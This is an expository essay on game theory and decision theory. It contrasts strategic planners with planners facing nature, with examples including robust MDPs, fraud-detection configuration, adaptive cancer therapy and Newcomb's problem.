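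They call such a rule a behavioural model. It takes the full payoffs of any game in which the players choose once and simultaneously, and returns a probability for each of one agent's acts. A behavioural model is strategic if it passes two tests:

- It is other-responsive if changing only the other agents' payoffs changes the agent's behaviour in at least one game.
- It is dominance-responsive if the agent always behaves differently in two games when an act is strictly dominant in one and strictly dominated in the other. A strictly dominant act is better for the agent than any alternative whatever the others do, and a strictly dominated act is worse than some particular alternative whatever they do.

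The second test is a weak requirement that the agent care about its own payoffs. When an act is dominant, the agent doesn't have to choose it, but its behaviour must change in some way. Equilibrium play passes both tests. Level-k play passes them from level 1 or level 2, depending on what level 0 does. If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player, such as one that guesses 33, needs only its own payoffs to find the act with the best average result, so it isn't strategic. A level-2 player, such as one that guesses 22, is strategic because it has to know what the level-1 player wants.

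Wright and Leyton-Brown then define a class of elementary rules. An elementary rule first uses one scoring function to reduce everyone's payoffs from each outcome to a single number. It can then choose an act from the table of scores by any method, however complex. Maximin, which chooses the act with the best worst case, is elementary because it scores each outcome by the agent's own payoff. A rule for achieving the largest total payoff scores each outcome by the sum of the payoffs, and a rule for achieving fairness scores it by the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents.

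The score must lose some information, or the restriction would have no effect. It could otherwise store payoffs of 0.31 and 0.72 as the single number 0.3712 by alternating their digits, and the rule could recover both. Wright and Leyton-Brown prohibit this with a "no smuggling" condition. The score must either depend on only one agent's payoff or, for each agent, give the same number to some pair of outcomes in which that agent's payoffs differ.

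Their main theorem is that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic if and only if it is not elementary. A rule that scores outcomes by total payoff shows why an elementary rule can't be strategic. Suppose that in one game, going up gives the agent 3 and the other player 1, while going down gives the agent 1 and the other player 3, whatever the other player does. In a second game, the results of going up and down are swapped. Every outcome in both games scores 4, so the rule behaves the same way in both. But up is dominant in the first game and dominated in the second, so the rule isn't dominance-responsive.

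The same construction works for any score that can be equal when the agent's own payoffs differ. Any other score depends only on the agent's own payoff, so the rule can't be other-responsive. Conversely, a dominance-responsive rule that isn't strategic must ignore everyone else's payoffs, so it can use the agent's own payoff as its score, which makes it elementary. Among dominance-responsive agents, then, the non-strategic ones are exactly those whose choices never depend on anyone else's payoffs.

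A rule that combines several elementary rules may not be elementary itself. Such a rule might sometimes pursue the agent's best possible payoff and sometimes the largest total payoff. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that these combinations still aren't strategic if their scores, taken together, also satisfy the condition against smuggling.

### Where the test falls short

A planner can be strategic in this sense without predicting what the other player will do. For example, a courteous planner uses maximin and breaks ties in favour of the act that could give the other player more. It is dominance-responsive because it never chooses a dominated act and always chooses a dominant one. Its tie-breaking rule also makes it other-responsive, so it counts as strategic.

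Wright and Leyton-Brown revised their definitions in 2022. The newer version, described in *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a rule could be a noisy best response to some prediction of the opponent. A noisy best response makes mistakes that lose a lot of payoff less often than mistakes that lose a little. The prediction must have the opponent favour any act that is dominant by a sufficient margin. If no such prediction would produce the rule's behaviour, the rule is "weakly non-strategic". This definition comes closer to the ordinary idea of reasoning about another person.

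d'Eon and colleagues applied the revised definition to GameNet, a neural network that predicts how people play one-shot games. Its designers had intended one part of the network to represent level-0 behaviour and another to add strategic reasoning. But GameNet predicted best when they used only the level-0 part, which suggested either that people don't reason in levels or that this part could already do the strategic reasoning.

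The second explanation is possible. d'Eon and colleagues showed how three layers of the supposedly non-strategic part can find the action that offers the opponent its highest possible payoff, discard every outcome in which the opponent does something else, and choose a noisy best response from the remaining outcomes. Their proof shows that the network can represent this reasoning, but not that training had produced it. They then built ElementaryNet, which must first compress the payoffs into single scores and can combine only elementary rules, so its level-0 part is provably weakly non-strategic. With a separate strategic part added, it predicted people's behaviour about as well as GameNet, but without that part it did significantly worse. This is better evidence that people reason in levels than a cluster of guesses near 33 and 22.

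Both versions of the test apply to games in which everyone chooses once and the payoffs are known. They give a yes-or-no answer, and Wright and Leyton-Brown leave open whether being strategic could be a matter of degree.

### Adversaries who need no model of a mind

Planning against a strategic opponent does not always require strategic reasoning. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is dominant, so a player who cares only about these payoffs does not need to predict what the other will do.

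The rules of an auction can have the same effect. Suppose the winner of the land pays the loser's bid instead of its own. A company that values the land at 60 should then bid exactly 60. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price if it won, and could lose it the land at a price it was willing to pay. The only extra wins from bidding more would be at prices above 60. The company's best bid no longer depends on the rival's valuation, as it did when the winner paid its own bid.

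In a two-player zero-sum game, the planner knows what the opponent wants because it is the opposite of what the planner wants. Albrecht and Stone describe the minimax method for such games as a special case of recursive modelling in which the opponent's payoffs are the planner's own with the sign reversed. In the earlier game between Row and Column, Row can secure 5 by studying its own payoffs, and may get 7 if Column makes a mistake. Guessing at random in the coin game likewise secures half the rounds.

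Wright and Leyton-Brown note that an elementary rule can compute equilibrium play for two-player zero-sum games. They still call the rule non-strategic because it would treat every other game as zero-sum too. The same holds for games in which a single function tracks each player's gain from switching acts, and for many learning rules that use only a player's own payoffs.

Minimax play needs no theory of the opponent's beliefs, but it may need an impossible amount of calculation. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that von Neumann's kind of play was valid for tic-tac-toe, where players can consider every possibility. He said that chess and checkers are interesting because they have no complete theory, and that war and business competition have none either. Expert chess players rely on incomplete judgements about which positions are good, so knowing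 how a particular opponent judges positions can help, even though the game is zero-sum.

Assuming the worst also loses more when the players' interests partly coincide. If the first robot in the survey used maximin, it would always go to P2, where it gets at least 2. But if the second robot can see P2, it will go there in its own interest, and the first robot could get 5 by going to P1. The first robot would lose 3 by treating the second as an enemy. To avoid this loss, it needs information about the second robot's goals and what that robot can see.

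Even in a zero-sum game, a planner may want more than it can guarantee. İşeri and Bayraktar (2026), in *The Learning Approach to Games*, imagine a rock-paper-scissors tournament with ten opponents. A player who randomly chooses each option a third of the time can't be exploited, but is very unlikely to win the tournament, because that strategy only breaks even on average against everyone. They conclude that competing players aim for more than being unexploitable. This is right when only first place counts, but a player who mainly wants to avoid losing money has good reason to randomise.

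A planner can exploit an opponent's mistakes without modelling what the opponent believes. If an opponent plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The planner can discover this by counting the opponent's moves, as it would count the flips of a biased coin. But if the opponent is counting too, it will soon switch to scissors, and it may even have played rock too often on purpose. İşeri and Bayraktar describe such a player's task as estimating the opponents' behaviour while deceiving their estimates. To do this, the planner needs a model of what its opponents believe about it.

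## Treating nature as an opponent and opponents as nature

A planner can turn a decision against nature into a game by imagining that an enemy controls nature. It can also turn a game into a decision against nature by assigning probabilities to the other player's actions. Both conversions have practical uses, but each changes the problem. An imagined enemy has powers that nature lacks, and fixed probabilities leave out how a real opponent would respond to a change of policy.

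### An enemy who sets the probabilities

In an MDP, the planner knows the probability of each next state. In practice, it usually has to estimate these probabilities from data, and the estimates may be wrong. A robust MDP therefore replaces them with an uncertainty set U, which contains every set of transition probabilities that the planner considers possible. The planner looks for the policy whose worst result over the whole set is the least bad:

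max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward from policy π if P gives the true transition probabilities.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives an example with two acts and a good outcome worth 10. The first act produces the good outcome with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the second with a probability of exactly 0.7. The first act is worth 6 in the worst case and the second is worth 7, so a robust planner chooses the second. A planner who thought every value from 0.6 to 0.9 equally likely would expect 7.5 from the first act and choose it.

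The minimum in the formula works like the move of a second player whose payoff is the negative of the planner's. Satia and Lave noticed this in 1973, in the first paper on robust MDPs. Under certain conditions, a robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game, and the best robust policy is the planner's equilibrium policy.

The form of the game depends on what the adversary can choose separately. If it can choose the transition probabilities separately for each action in each state, the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular. The planner then picks an action, and the adversary sees it before picking the transition probabilities, so the planner never needs to randomise.

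If the enemy must choose the probabilities for all the acts in a state together, before seeing which act the planner picks, the set is s-rectangular and the players move simultaneously. The planner may then need to randomise, as in the coin game. Suppose two roads leave a junction, and the enemy decides which one leads somewhere good. If the planner always takes the same road, the enemy can make it the bad one, but picking a road at random guarantees an even chance of ending up somewhere good.

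Some engineers model the adversary as a second neural network and train it to disturb the first. Garrido-Merchán points out that the networks take turns if the second receives the first one's action as an input, and move simultaneously if it doesn't.

The equivalence has conditions because the two models give the enemy different powers. In a stochastic game, the second player can randomise and adapt its choices to what has happened. In a robust MDP, the enemy chooses the probabilities once and can't change them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that this difference doesn't matter for discounted rewards if the uncertainty set is rectangular and compact (closed and bounded). In the simultaneous game, the set must also be convex (it contains every mixture of its members). Both players then have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. *Beyond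 discounted returns* (2023) proves that, with a convex and compact s-rectangular set, an enemy who can adapt to the history does no more harm than one who can't.

The correspondence is less reliable if the planner maximizes its long-run average reward. Good play in a simultaneous game may then depend on the whole history, which the enemy in a robust MDP can't use. Such a game may not have a value if there are infinitely many actions to choose from, as when an enemy picks from a range of probabilities, according to the literature review in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025).

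These models contain a second player but don't represent its beliefs. Like minimax play in other zero-sum games, robust planning doesn't require the ability to reason about other minds.

### Powers that nature lacks

The formula for a robust MDP takes the minimum over transition probabilities after the policy is chosen, so it models nature as an opponent that knows the policy. Real transition probabilities do not depend on the planner's policy, but those in the model may.

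A rectangular model also lets the enemy combine misfortunes that can't occur together. Suppose a pilot flies to a town and back on a day when the wind blows steadily from either the east or the west. Each leg takes one hour with a tailwind and two with a headwind, so the round trip takes three hours whichever way the wind blows. In a rectangular model, the enemy chooses the wind for each leg separately and gives the pilot a headwind both ways. The model's worst case is four hours, so the pilot may cancel a trip she had enough fuel to make.

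A model that linked the two legs would be more accurate but could be much harder to solve. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The imagined enemy can also take away the benefit of learning. Suppose that at the junction, one road always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and that both lead back to the junction. The planner doesn't know which road is which. Each round trip takes two steps, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. By Grand-Clément's formulas for this problem, a planner who chooses at random every time expects a total of

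½ × 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37.

A planner who chooses at random once, sees where the road leads and takes the good road from then on expects

0.9 × (½ + 0.81/(1 − 0.81)) ≈ 4.29.

The second planner can expect this total whichever road is the good one. But if the enemy can swap the roads before each trip, the planner learns nothing from the first trip about the next, and no policy guarantees more than 2.37. The guarantee also falls to 2.37 if the roads stay fixed but the uncertainty set includes every mixture of the two possibilities. In the worst case, each road then leads to the reward half the time, so the planner has nothing useful to learn.

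### Plans that work whatever happens

Some planning methods use no probabilities and list only the possible outcomes of each act. A plan must then succeed whichever outcome occurs. Engineers use this approach in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a controller that is guaranteed to meet a specification, such as never letting a robot fall down the stairs. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a game in which the environment is the adversary and wins if the specification is violated.

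The program first marks every state that the robot must avoid. It then marks every state in which each available act could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In every unmarked state, the robot has at least one act that keeps it out of the marked states whatever happens. Engineers can use the marks to build a "shield" that blocks any act chosen by a learned policy if it could take the robot into a marked state.

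Treating nature as an opponent gives a one-in-a-million accident the same weight as one with an even chance of happening, so it can rule out every useful plan. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass through a door that sometimes jams. No plan is certain to get the robot through, because the door might jam every time. Researchers in automated planning often accept a plan that keeps trying, on the assumption that the door will eventually open. That assumption is reasonable if the door is faulty, but not if someone is holding it shut.

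### Is the caution wasted?

Wiener thought that a scientist who guards against a malicious nature wastes effort on tricks that nobody will play. The junction example supports this view. Real roads don't move, so a planner that prepares for an enemy who swaps them needlessly loses 1.92 of the 4.29 it could have had.

The objection is weaker when the enemy can choose only among possibilities consistent with the data. Suppose a planner builds its uncertainty set by a statistical method that has a 95% chance of capturing the true probabilities. The robust policy then has at least a 95% chance of doing at least as well as its calculated worst case. The proof, which Grand-Clément leaves as an exercise, is that if the true probabilities are in the set, the result can't be worse than the worst in the set.

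This guarantee doesn't require nature to be malicious or the planner to say how likely each possibility is. The uncertainty set usually shrinks as observations accumulate, so the planner becomes less cautious as it learns. In Garrido-Merchán's example, choosing the second act gives up 0.5 on average if all values from 0.6 to 0.9 are equally likely, but avoids a possible expected loss of 1. That may not be worthwhile for a chemist who can repeat a cheap test the next day, but it may be for a doctor choosing a dose with little data. Wiener is right about nature's motives, but a planner can have good reasons for caution that don't depend on them.

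### Putting probabilities on an opponent's act

During the Second World War, Wiener worked on a mathematical theory of prediction to help anti-aircraft guns hit their targets. His method assumed that the statistical pattern of a plane's past movements would continue, so it treated the pilot much as a forecaster treats the weather. It could work only if pilots didn't change how they flew in response to the guns.

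Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey defended a general version of this approach in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). They argued that a player should put a probability on each thing the opponent might do, based on what the player believes about that opponent, and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The player doesn't need to find an equilibrium. The number of players and whether the game is zero-sum also matter much less, because the player makes the same kind of calculation in every case.

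John Harsanyi replied that this throws away the essential information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) gives an example that shows how much this information can matter. One company, the leader, chooses between product designs A and B. A second company, the follower, sees the choice and responds with C or D. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, and *a* is a number between 0 and 30.

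| | Follower picks C | Follower picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks A | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| Leader picks B | 30, *a* | 10, 30 − *a* |

If *a* is 10, the follower responds to either design with D, so the leader does best by picking A, which gives it 20. If *a* rises to 20, the follower responds to B with C, and the leader can get 30 by picking B. The leader's payoffs and the record of the follower's past choices haven't changed, so a leader who takes its probabilities from that record will keep picking A and miss the extra 10.

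But Kadane and Larkey's proposal lets the leader consider the follower's payoffs. A leader who knows that *a* has risen can raise its probability for C and then maximise expected utility as they recommend. They object only to a theory that dictates what the leader must believe. Harsanyi's information can also be false, as it was in Nagel's guessing game, where a player who relied on it would have done badly.

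Harsanyi is right that an opponent's incentives are evidence, and a planner that ignores them will make worse forecasts when they change. But this doesn't mean the planner should expect equilibrium play. With the freedom that Kadane and Larkey allow, a planner may assign zero probability to what its opponent is actually doing, which is known as the grain-of-truth problem.

### Configuring detection software

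A dispute over fraud and intrusion detection software shows what these choices mean in practice. A firm monitors a user who may commit fraud. It can make its software more sensitive, which catches more fraud but also produces more false alarms. It also decides how often to investigate when the software raises an alarm and when it doesn't.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that many firms are wrong to configure these systems with decision theory, which assumes that attackers don't respond to the configuration. Game theory accounts for their response. They made the same argument about fraud detection in *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004), and Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, extended it to how much firms should spend on security.

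For example, suppose an investigation costs the firm 1 and an undetected fraud costs it 10. The user gains 2 from fraud but pays a penalty of 4 if the firm catches it. Let D be the probability that the software raises an alarm when there is fraud, and suppose that an honest user sets off a false alarm with probability D². The firm investigates every alarm and nothing else.

Under decision theory, the firm estimates the probability of fraud, ψ, and treats it as fixed. Its expected cost is

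ψ(10 − 9D) + (1 − ψ)D²,

which is lowest at D = 4.5ψ/(1 − ψ), as long as this is no more than 1.

Under game theory, the firm starts with the user's decision. The user expects 2 − 4D from committing fraud, so a detection rate of 50% is just enough to remove the temptation. A higher rate would only add false alarms. The firm therefore chooses 50%, the user stays honest, and the firm pays 0.25 on average to investigate false alarms. Once the user responds to the firm's choice, the decision-theoretic method gives these results:

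| Firm's estimate of fraud | Detection rate it chooses | What the user does | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | Commits fraud | 7.87 |
| 10% | 50% | Stays honest | 0.25 |
| 15% | 79% | Stays honest | 0.63 |

With the low estimate, the firm makes fraud profitable, and with the high one it pays for needless investigations. At 10%, it happens to choose the same rate as it would under game theory. This matches what Cavusoglu and Raghunathan reported, which is that firms usually pay less if they use game theory, because decision theory often makes the software too sensitive or not sensitive enough. They also reported that decision theory costs the same or less when the two methods recommend similar enough configurations.

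Van Binsbergen and Marx replied that the comparison was unfair to decision analysis, the applied form of decision theory. A firm can draw a decision tree in which its configuration comes first and the user's response follows as a chance event. If the firm bases the probabilities of that response on the user's best response to each configuration, the tree gives the same policy as game theory. Van Binsbergen and Marx prove this for any two-player game in which the second player sees the first player's move and always has a single best response.

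They also found a mistake in the original solution. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan had looked for the cheapest configuration that makes the user strictly prefer honesty, but there is no cheapest one. In the illustration, a detection rate of 51% deters the user, but 50.1% does so more cheaply, and 50.01% more cheaply still. The equilibrium is at exactly 50%, where the user is indifferent and stays honest. The correction doesn't change the recommended rate.

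Van Binsbergen and Marx's reply succeeds, but it relies partly on game theory. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's criticism of firms that take the probability of fraud as given still stands. Van Binsbergen and Marx show that the fault lies in where that probability comes from, and that a decision tree with better probabilities avoids it. They accept that game theory is useful for suggesting those probabilities.

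They also give a case in which the two approaches differ. An employer decides whether to inspect a worker, who simultaneously decides whether to shirk. The wage is 10, working costs the worker 4, an inspection costs the employer 2, and the work is worth 20. The employer doesn't pay a worker it catches shirking. If the employer expects a lot of shirking, it will always inspect. The worker will then never shirk, so the employer will stop inspecting, and the worker will start shirking again. Solving one decision tree after the other repeats this cycle endlessly. In equilibrium, the employer inspects 40% of the time and the worker shirks 20% of the time. A pair of trees can represent this equilibrium if both players may randomise, but no single pass through the trees will find it.

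The employer would do better if it could move first. Its expected payoff in equilibrium is 6. If it could commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 40% of the time, and the worker knew this, the worker would never shirk and the employer would get about 9.2. The firm with the detection software needs a similar commitment to investigate alarms. Once the user is honest, every alarm is false, and a firm that decided each case afresh would stop investigating. The user would then have no reason to stay honest. Kydland and Prescott's governments face the same problem.

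### Adversarial risk analysis

To use game theory, the firm must know the user's payoffs, which Cavusoglu and Raghunathan admit are difficult to estimate. Decision theory requires only the probability of an attack, which is easier to obtain. A small error in estimating the payoffs can be expensive. If the firm in the illustration believes a detection rate of 40% will deter the user, but the rate needed is 50%, the user commits fraud and the firm's expected cost is 6.4.

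David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks offered a compromise in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), developed with problems such as counterterrorism in mind. Like Kadane and Larkey, they have the planner put probabilities on the opponent's acts and maximise expected utility. As Harsanyi would want, they derive those probabilities from a model of the opponent's decision, but they do not assume that the players' payoffs are common knowledge.

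The planner first assigns probabilities to what the opponent might want and believe. It then draws one possibility at random and works out the opponent's best response to each of the planner's acts. It repeats this many times, and the share of draws in which the opponent chooses a given response becomes the planner's probability for that response.

Suppose the firm thinks the detection rate needed to deter the user is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%. If it sets the rate at 50%, its best single guess, it has a 50% chance of facing fraud, and its expected cost is about 2.88. If it sets the rate at 60%, the user stays honest in every case, and the cost is 0.36. The firm should therefore choose 60%. False alarms then cost it 0.11 more than they would if it knew the threshold was 50%, but it is protected against a much larger loss.

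The method is harder to apply when the players move simultaneously, because the opponent's best act depends on what it expects the planner to do. The planner must also assign probabilities to those expectations, which brings back the regress from the previous section. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks stop the regress where the planner has no further information, much as Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee do. In this model, the opponent's expectations are the planner's guesses, so they stay the same if the planner changes its policy. If the opponent learns of the change, for example from someone inside the firm, the forecast is wrong.

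## Environments that adapt without foresight and predictors without a stake

Wiener argued that nature doesn't try to frustrate the scientist, but he made an exception for germs, whose mutations "at least appear" to be a deliberate countermove. Germs and tumours change in response to treatment, as an opponent would, but they can't prepare for a treatment that hasn't begun. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, forecasts what the planner will do but gains nothing from the result. Because each case has one feature of an adversary and lacks another, together they test whether policy-invariance, the condition that an environment responds only to the history and the present act, is a useful way to distinguish nature from adversaries.

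### Treating a tumour as a follower

A tumour usually contains many cells that a drug can kill and a few that it can't. Doctors treating advanced cancer commonly give the highest dose the patient can tolerate until scans show the tumour growing again. The drug kills the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones then multiply without competitors.

*Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (Staňková, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes treatment as a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which the leader moves first and takes into account how the follower will respond. A physician can foresee how a tumour will respond to a drug, while the cells can adapt only to conditions they have already met. A physician who changes drugs only after the tumour has progressed gives up this advantage. The paper compares her to a dog that runs straight at a squirrel and so follows it in a wide arc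 to the nearest tree, whereas coyotes have learned where squirrels go and run to the tree.

*Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of a fishery to show how much this kind of foresight can be worth. The fish with the best access to food are also the easiest to catch. Heavy fishing favours fish with different habits, which escape the nets more often, but the water can support fewer of them. With the paper's parameter values, the fish begin to change at a fishing effort of 0.45.

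A manager who plans only for the fish as they are now will fish harder than this, find that the fish have become harder to catch, and fish harder still. The manager's choices and the fish's evolution reach equilibrium at an effort of about 0.64, where the manager earns about 1,530 in the model's units. A manager who foresees the evolution stops at 0.45 and earns about 2,250. If the most profitable effort had been below 0.45 to begin with, both managers would have chosen it, because fishing at that level doesn't change which fish do best.

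### A trial in prostate cancer

Doctors use the same foresight in adaptive therapy, when a cure is unlikely. Resistant cells tend to compete poorly without the drug. If doctors stop treatment while many sensitive cells remain, those cells hold back the resistant ones, and the drug should work again the next time.

A model shows when this happens. Let S and R be the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, and K the number of cells their surroundings can support. The growth rate of the resistant population is proportional to

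1 − (R + αS)/K,

where α measures how strongly each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones. If R is small, the resistant population shrinks whenever S is greater than K/α. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, had assumed before their trial that α was about 2, which would require the sensitive cells to fill half the available space. They later estimated it at about 6, so a sixth would be enough.

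Their trial, at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, enrolled 17 men whose prostate cancer had spread and was growing despite treatment to suppress testosterone. The men took abiraterone, which blocks an enzyme that some cancer cells use to make their own testosterone. The researchers tracked each tumour through PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when a man's PSA had fallen by more than half, and restarted it when his PSA returned to its original level. For comparison, they identified 16 men from the hospital's records who had met the same entry conditions but had chosen continuous treatment.

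| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Men still in the trial without progression | 4 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy also took about 54% as much abiraterone. The differences are large, but the two groups weren't randomized, and the men who chose the trial may have been healthier in ways the records don't show. The samples are also small. Zhang and colleagues put the death rate under adaptive therapy at 41% of the rate under continuous treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 83%. That interval corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.01, which is weaker evidence than their reported p-value of less than 0.001.

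The trial's first report, *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017), covered 11 men. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised it for leaving out several blood measurements that help predict how patients will do on abiraterone, and for comparing men who had already responded to the drug with 546 men in an earlier trial who had not yet taken it when they enrolled. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, conceded that their comparison groups were imperfect. They showed that the two Moffitt groups had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread, but the hospital had not routinely taken one of Mistry's blood measurements in the continuous group. They had planned a randomised trial to confirm the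 result, but doctors had meanwhile started using abiraterone earlier in the disease.

Most of the men on adaptive therapy eventually got worse too. Zhang and colleagues think the men took the drug for too long in each cycle, because the trial required scans to confirm each response and the scans took place only every three months. In their simulations, stopping promptly controls the cancer for longer. But they fitted the simulations to the same patients, so a new trial would have to test this explanation.

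Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for earlier randomised trials of intermittent hormone treatment, which found little or no difference in outcomes, according to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*. Patients in one of those trials first had eight months of continuous treatment, which they believe left too few sensitive cells for the method to work. ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, a randomised trial with a target of 84 patients in Australia and New Zealand, should give better evidence, but in August 2026 it was still in follow-up and had posted no results. Until a randomised trial has results, Mistry's conclusion that nobody has shown adaptive therapy to be superior remains reasonable.

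### Does the physician face a game?

A tumour adapts to the doses it receives, even if the physician planned different ones. Stein and colleagues write the trait that the followers evolve as u*(m), a best response to the leader's constant choice m, which can look like a response to the leader's policy. But a tumour reaches u*(m) only after the dose m has acted on many generations of cells. Two physicians who have given the same treatments so far, and who give the same dose today, face the same chances of each outcome, whatever each intends to do next month. A tumour is therefore policy-invariant, in the same grade as a thermostat.

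The physician's problem is a POMDP. The hidden state is the number of cells of each type and how resistant they are, and PSA is the observation. Past drugs matter only through the cells they have left behind, so the state contains everything relevant about earlier treatment. Stein and colleagues themselves classify the leader's task over time as an optimal control problem.

*The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* draws the distinction differently, according to how the physician chooses. It describes her as "not a real player" if she follows switching rules set in advance, as in the kind of adaptive therapy the trial used, and as a true player if she optimises her treatment. But how she chooses doesn't affect what she is choosing against, since someone who carefully optimises a thermostat's settings still doesn't have an opponent.

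One practical consequence of classifying the problem as a POMDP is that the physician can trust her experiments, because a tumour can't fake a response to attract the wrong treatment, as a human opponent who knew the purpose of the test might. Staňková and colleagues suggest probing a tumour with short courses of different drugs. In their illustration, standard hormone treatment reduces one tumour's PSA from 1.0 to 0.5, and abiraterone later reduces it from 1.0 to only 0.7, which means few of the tumour's cells make their own testosterone. In a second tumour, the levels fall to 0.6 and 0.5, which suggests combining the drugs.

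The physician also doesn't need anyone to believe her, because cells form no expectations, unlike the worker whose employer did better by committing to inspections. The fishery manager who has settled on an effort of 0.45 could raise it to 0.475 and earn about 5 more until the fish evolved. The later losses give her a reason to hold back, so she needs patience but doesn't have to keep a promise against her own interest.

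Planning for the worst case would be a mistake in adaptive therapy. An enemy controlling the tumour would preserve its resistant cells during each break in treatment. If the therapy works, it works because natural selection favours the sensitive cells during the break, even though this makes the tumour easier to treat later.

The classification of infections also depends on where the history begins. Suppose a hospital always tries the same antibiotic first. Its bacteria will gradually become resistant, and a new patient may catch them from someone who has already had the drug. Her infection depends partly on the hospital's policy if the history begins when she arrives, but only on what the earlier patients' doctors did if the history includes those patients.

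### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A planner faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

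| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the planner performs the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, as it does for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

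Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it can cause, and the planner's choice can't change what is already in the box. If the box is full with probability p, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both has an expected value $1,000 higher, whatever p is. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always get a million dollars. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly, and that someone who finds the opaque box empty would have done worse by taking it alone. They also argue that evidential theorists mistake evidence of a good outcome for a way to bring it about. If a gene caused both a liking for coffee and heart disease, giving up coffee might be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it wouldn't reduce their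 risk of heart disease.

The two theories agree more about policies. If the planner can choose a policy before the predictor makes its forecast, the policy helps cause the forecast, so causal decision theory also recommends committing to take one box. Once the boxes are in place, however, it recommends breaking that commitment. Kydland and Prescott's government had the same difficulty with its promise of low taxes.

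Newcomb's problem is not policy-invariant. In Nozick's version, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the planner will choose at random. Suppose one planner has a policy of taking only the opaque box, and another decides by tossing a coin and ends up taking only the opaque box too. They have the same history and perform the same act, but the first finds a million dollars and the second finds nothing. The predictor isn't opposing either of them, since it doesn't profit from the money it withholds.

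### Is the predictor a player?

Newcomb's problem can also be read as a leader-follower game in which the planner leads. The predictor acts first, but it already knows the planner's policy, so it has the information of a player who moves second. Suppose it gets a payoff of 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Its best response is to fill the box if the planner's policy is to take one box, and to leave it empty if her policy is to take both. A planner who can commit in advance is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so she commits to taking one box.

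If the predictor couldn't observe the policy, taking both boxes would be dominant. The predictor would expect this, so in equilibrium one box would be empty and the payoff would be $1,000. As in the fishery, the leader does better by taking the follower's response into account.

Newcomb's problem doesn't give the predictor a payoff, and some predictors follow rules that no sensible payoff explains. Imagine one that fills the box for planners who decide by tossing a fair coin, but leaves it empty for a planner certain to take one box and for a planner certain to take both. Its expected payoff against the coin-tosser is the average of its payoffs against the other two, so if it does better by leaving the box empty for each of them, it must also do better by leaving it empty for the coin-tosser. The only payoffs that fit its behaviour make it indifferent between filling the box and leaving it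 empty, so they don't explain why it treats the planners differently. The predictor could be said to like indecision for its own sake, but then any rule would count as the pursuit of some aim.

The planner can still find her best policy against this predictor. Tossing a coin gets her $1,000,500 on average, while a fixed choice gets her at most $1,000. She needs to know the rule that connects her policy to the contents of the box, and assigning the predictor a payoff would add nothing to that rule.

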